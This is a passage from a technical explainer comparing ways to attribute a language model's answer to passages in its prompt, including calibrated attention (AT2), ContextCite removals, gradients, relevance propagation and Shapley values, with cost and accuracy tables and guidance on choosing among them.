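| Base | Distracting | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| Base | Random | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | Distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

A model that rarely abstains, like this base model, could give nearly every passage a high distracting effect even when it answers correctly.

The table also shows why a removal test should record more than the probability of the wrong answer. If an engineer replaces the railway passage with random text and "1890" becomes much less likely, the model may now answer "1964" or refuse to answer. Yeh and Li argue that outputs alone can't show whether a change came from using the evidence, suppressing what the model already knew, or deliberately refusing. Refusals are easy to count, but the other two can produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside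 the model.

### Attention calibrated against removals

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose AT2, a method that uses passage removals to learn how much to rely on each head's attention. They trained it on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, so training takes about as much compute as 64,000 ordinary runs of the model.

After that, scoring an answer from Llama-3.1-8B takes less than half as long as one forward pass and about an eighth as long as one backward pass, even when the attention weights have to be recomputed. Since ContextCite needs about 32 forward passes for every answer, AT2 uses less compute overall after about 2,000 answers.

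On four datasets, with 400 examples from each, AT2 consistently predicted the effects of removals better than average attention and gradients did, and about as well as ContextCite's linear fit with many removals. It worked well on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Training AT2 on a general set of instructions gave about the same accuracy as training it on the task itself, which suggests that its coefficients reflect fairly stable roles of the attention heads.

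The gradient method in this comparison sums the absolute values of the gradient. Unlike integrated gradients, it does not multiply by the input or average over steps, so its weak results are not evidence against integrated gradients. The results do add to doubts about judging attention by its agreement with gradients, because a combination of attention weights predicted the effects of removing passages better here.

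Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested AT2 by using it to prune HotpotQA prompts. Across 4,000 examples, keeping the passages AT2 ranked highest improved answers more than keeping those chosen by average attention or by a linear fit with 32 removals. All three methods kept the same number of passages, so shorter prompts alone can't explain AT2's advantage. However, they had trained this version of AT2 on HotpotQA.

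#### One score for two possible answers

Even with calibration, the attention weights that help to produce a token don't depend on which token the model chooses, because they are computed before the choice. If the model gives "1890" a probability of 0.5 and "1964" a probability of 0.4, the weights are the same whichever year it outputs. For an answer of one token, AT2 would give each passage the same score in both cases. But removing the railway passage should make "1890" less likely and "1964" more likely.

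AT2 could show that two passages both matter without showing which output each one supports. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using "cat" and "dog" as the possible outputs. It is especially serious for distraction, where the model often has to choose between a correct answer from the gold passage and a wrong one from a hard distractor.

They also acknowledge that attention weights capture only first-order effects, not interactions between parts of the prompt. With the duplicates, a head that attends to dates might give both passages high scores. These scores would be more helpful than leave-one-out's, which are low for both passages, but they would greatly overstate the effect of removing just one.

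When training AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed text by masking attention to it in all layers and heads. Liu's experiments with masked filler showed that masking alone can lower accuracy, so the effects AT2 learns to predict may differ from those of deleting the text.

#### Adding the chosen word

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) compute their score by multiplying each head's attention by a learned coefficient and by how strongly the head's output directly supports the word the model produced. A head that supports only "1964" would then count for little when the model answers "1890".

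They compared this score with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts from the answer's logit and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer according to their contributions. The test used passages edited to contain a false answer, so that a model giving this answer must have taken it from the passage. These are the percentages of cases in which each method located the right word:

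| Model | Weighted attention | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 98 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 99 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84 | 96 |

For two of the three models, attention did almost as well and didn't need the backward pass. Another experiment shows that attention in some heads can cause copying, which is why attention can work for copied answers. Kahardipraja and colleagues placed the title of a poem in an unrelated biography and made 40 heads in the Llama model attend to the title. The model reproduced it with a recall of 93 percent, against 16 percent when they changed randomly chosen heads instead.

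Attention scores were less useful for finding the important heads. In the Llama model, removing 20 heads chosen by relevance propagation reduced recall about as much as removing 100 chosen by an older attention-based method. Locating the source of a copied word is also easier than explaining an error that any of several passages could have caused, because only one passage contains the copied word.

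### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they cost and in what they would show for the two passages with the same wrong date.

| Method | Extra work for each answer | Access needed | Result for the two duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | Almost none | Attention weights | May highlight both |
| Calibrated attention | Under half a forward pass, after training | Attention weights or hidden states | May highlight both |
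| Gradient times input | One backward pass | The full model | Low for both if the output is saturated |
| Integrated gradients | One backward pass per step | The full model | About 0.40 each |
| Leave-one-out | One run per passage | Probability of the answer | 0.05 each |
| Random removal and linear fit | About 32 runs | Probability of the answer | About 0.40 each, but too low with many copies |
| Exact Shapley values | A run for every subset | Probability of the answer | 0.40 each |
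| Distracting effect | One short run per passage | Probability of abstaining | High for both |

The published tests of ContextCite and AT2 average over all of a model's responses, right and wrong, so they don't show how well the methods work on distraction errors. Those errors could be harder to trace, since they often involve close competition between two answers.

Calibrated attention is a reasonable substitute for removal when the task is to score thousands of answers from the same model and the only question is which passages probably mattered. The coefficients have to come from that model, and a sample of real removals should confirm that they still predict well on the prompts in question. Calibrated attention isn't a good substitute when the decision depends on a single error, on which of two answers a passage supports, or on the effect of removing one of several similar passages.

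With only a few passages, there is little reason to approximate. Five passages have 32 subsets, so running them all takes as much compute as a typical ContextCite fit and directly shows which passages duplicate each other and which act in combination. For longer prompts, an engineer can shortlist passages by calibrated attention, add any that repeat the wrong answer, and then remove the listed passages one at a time and together. The test should record the probabilities of the right answer, the wrong answer and a refusal.
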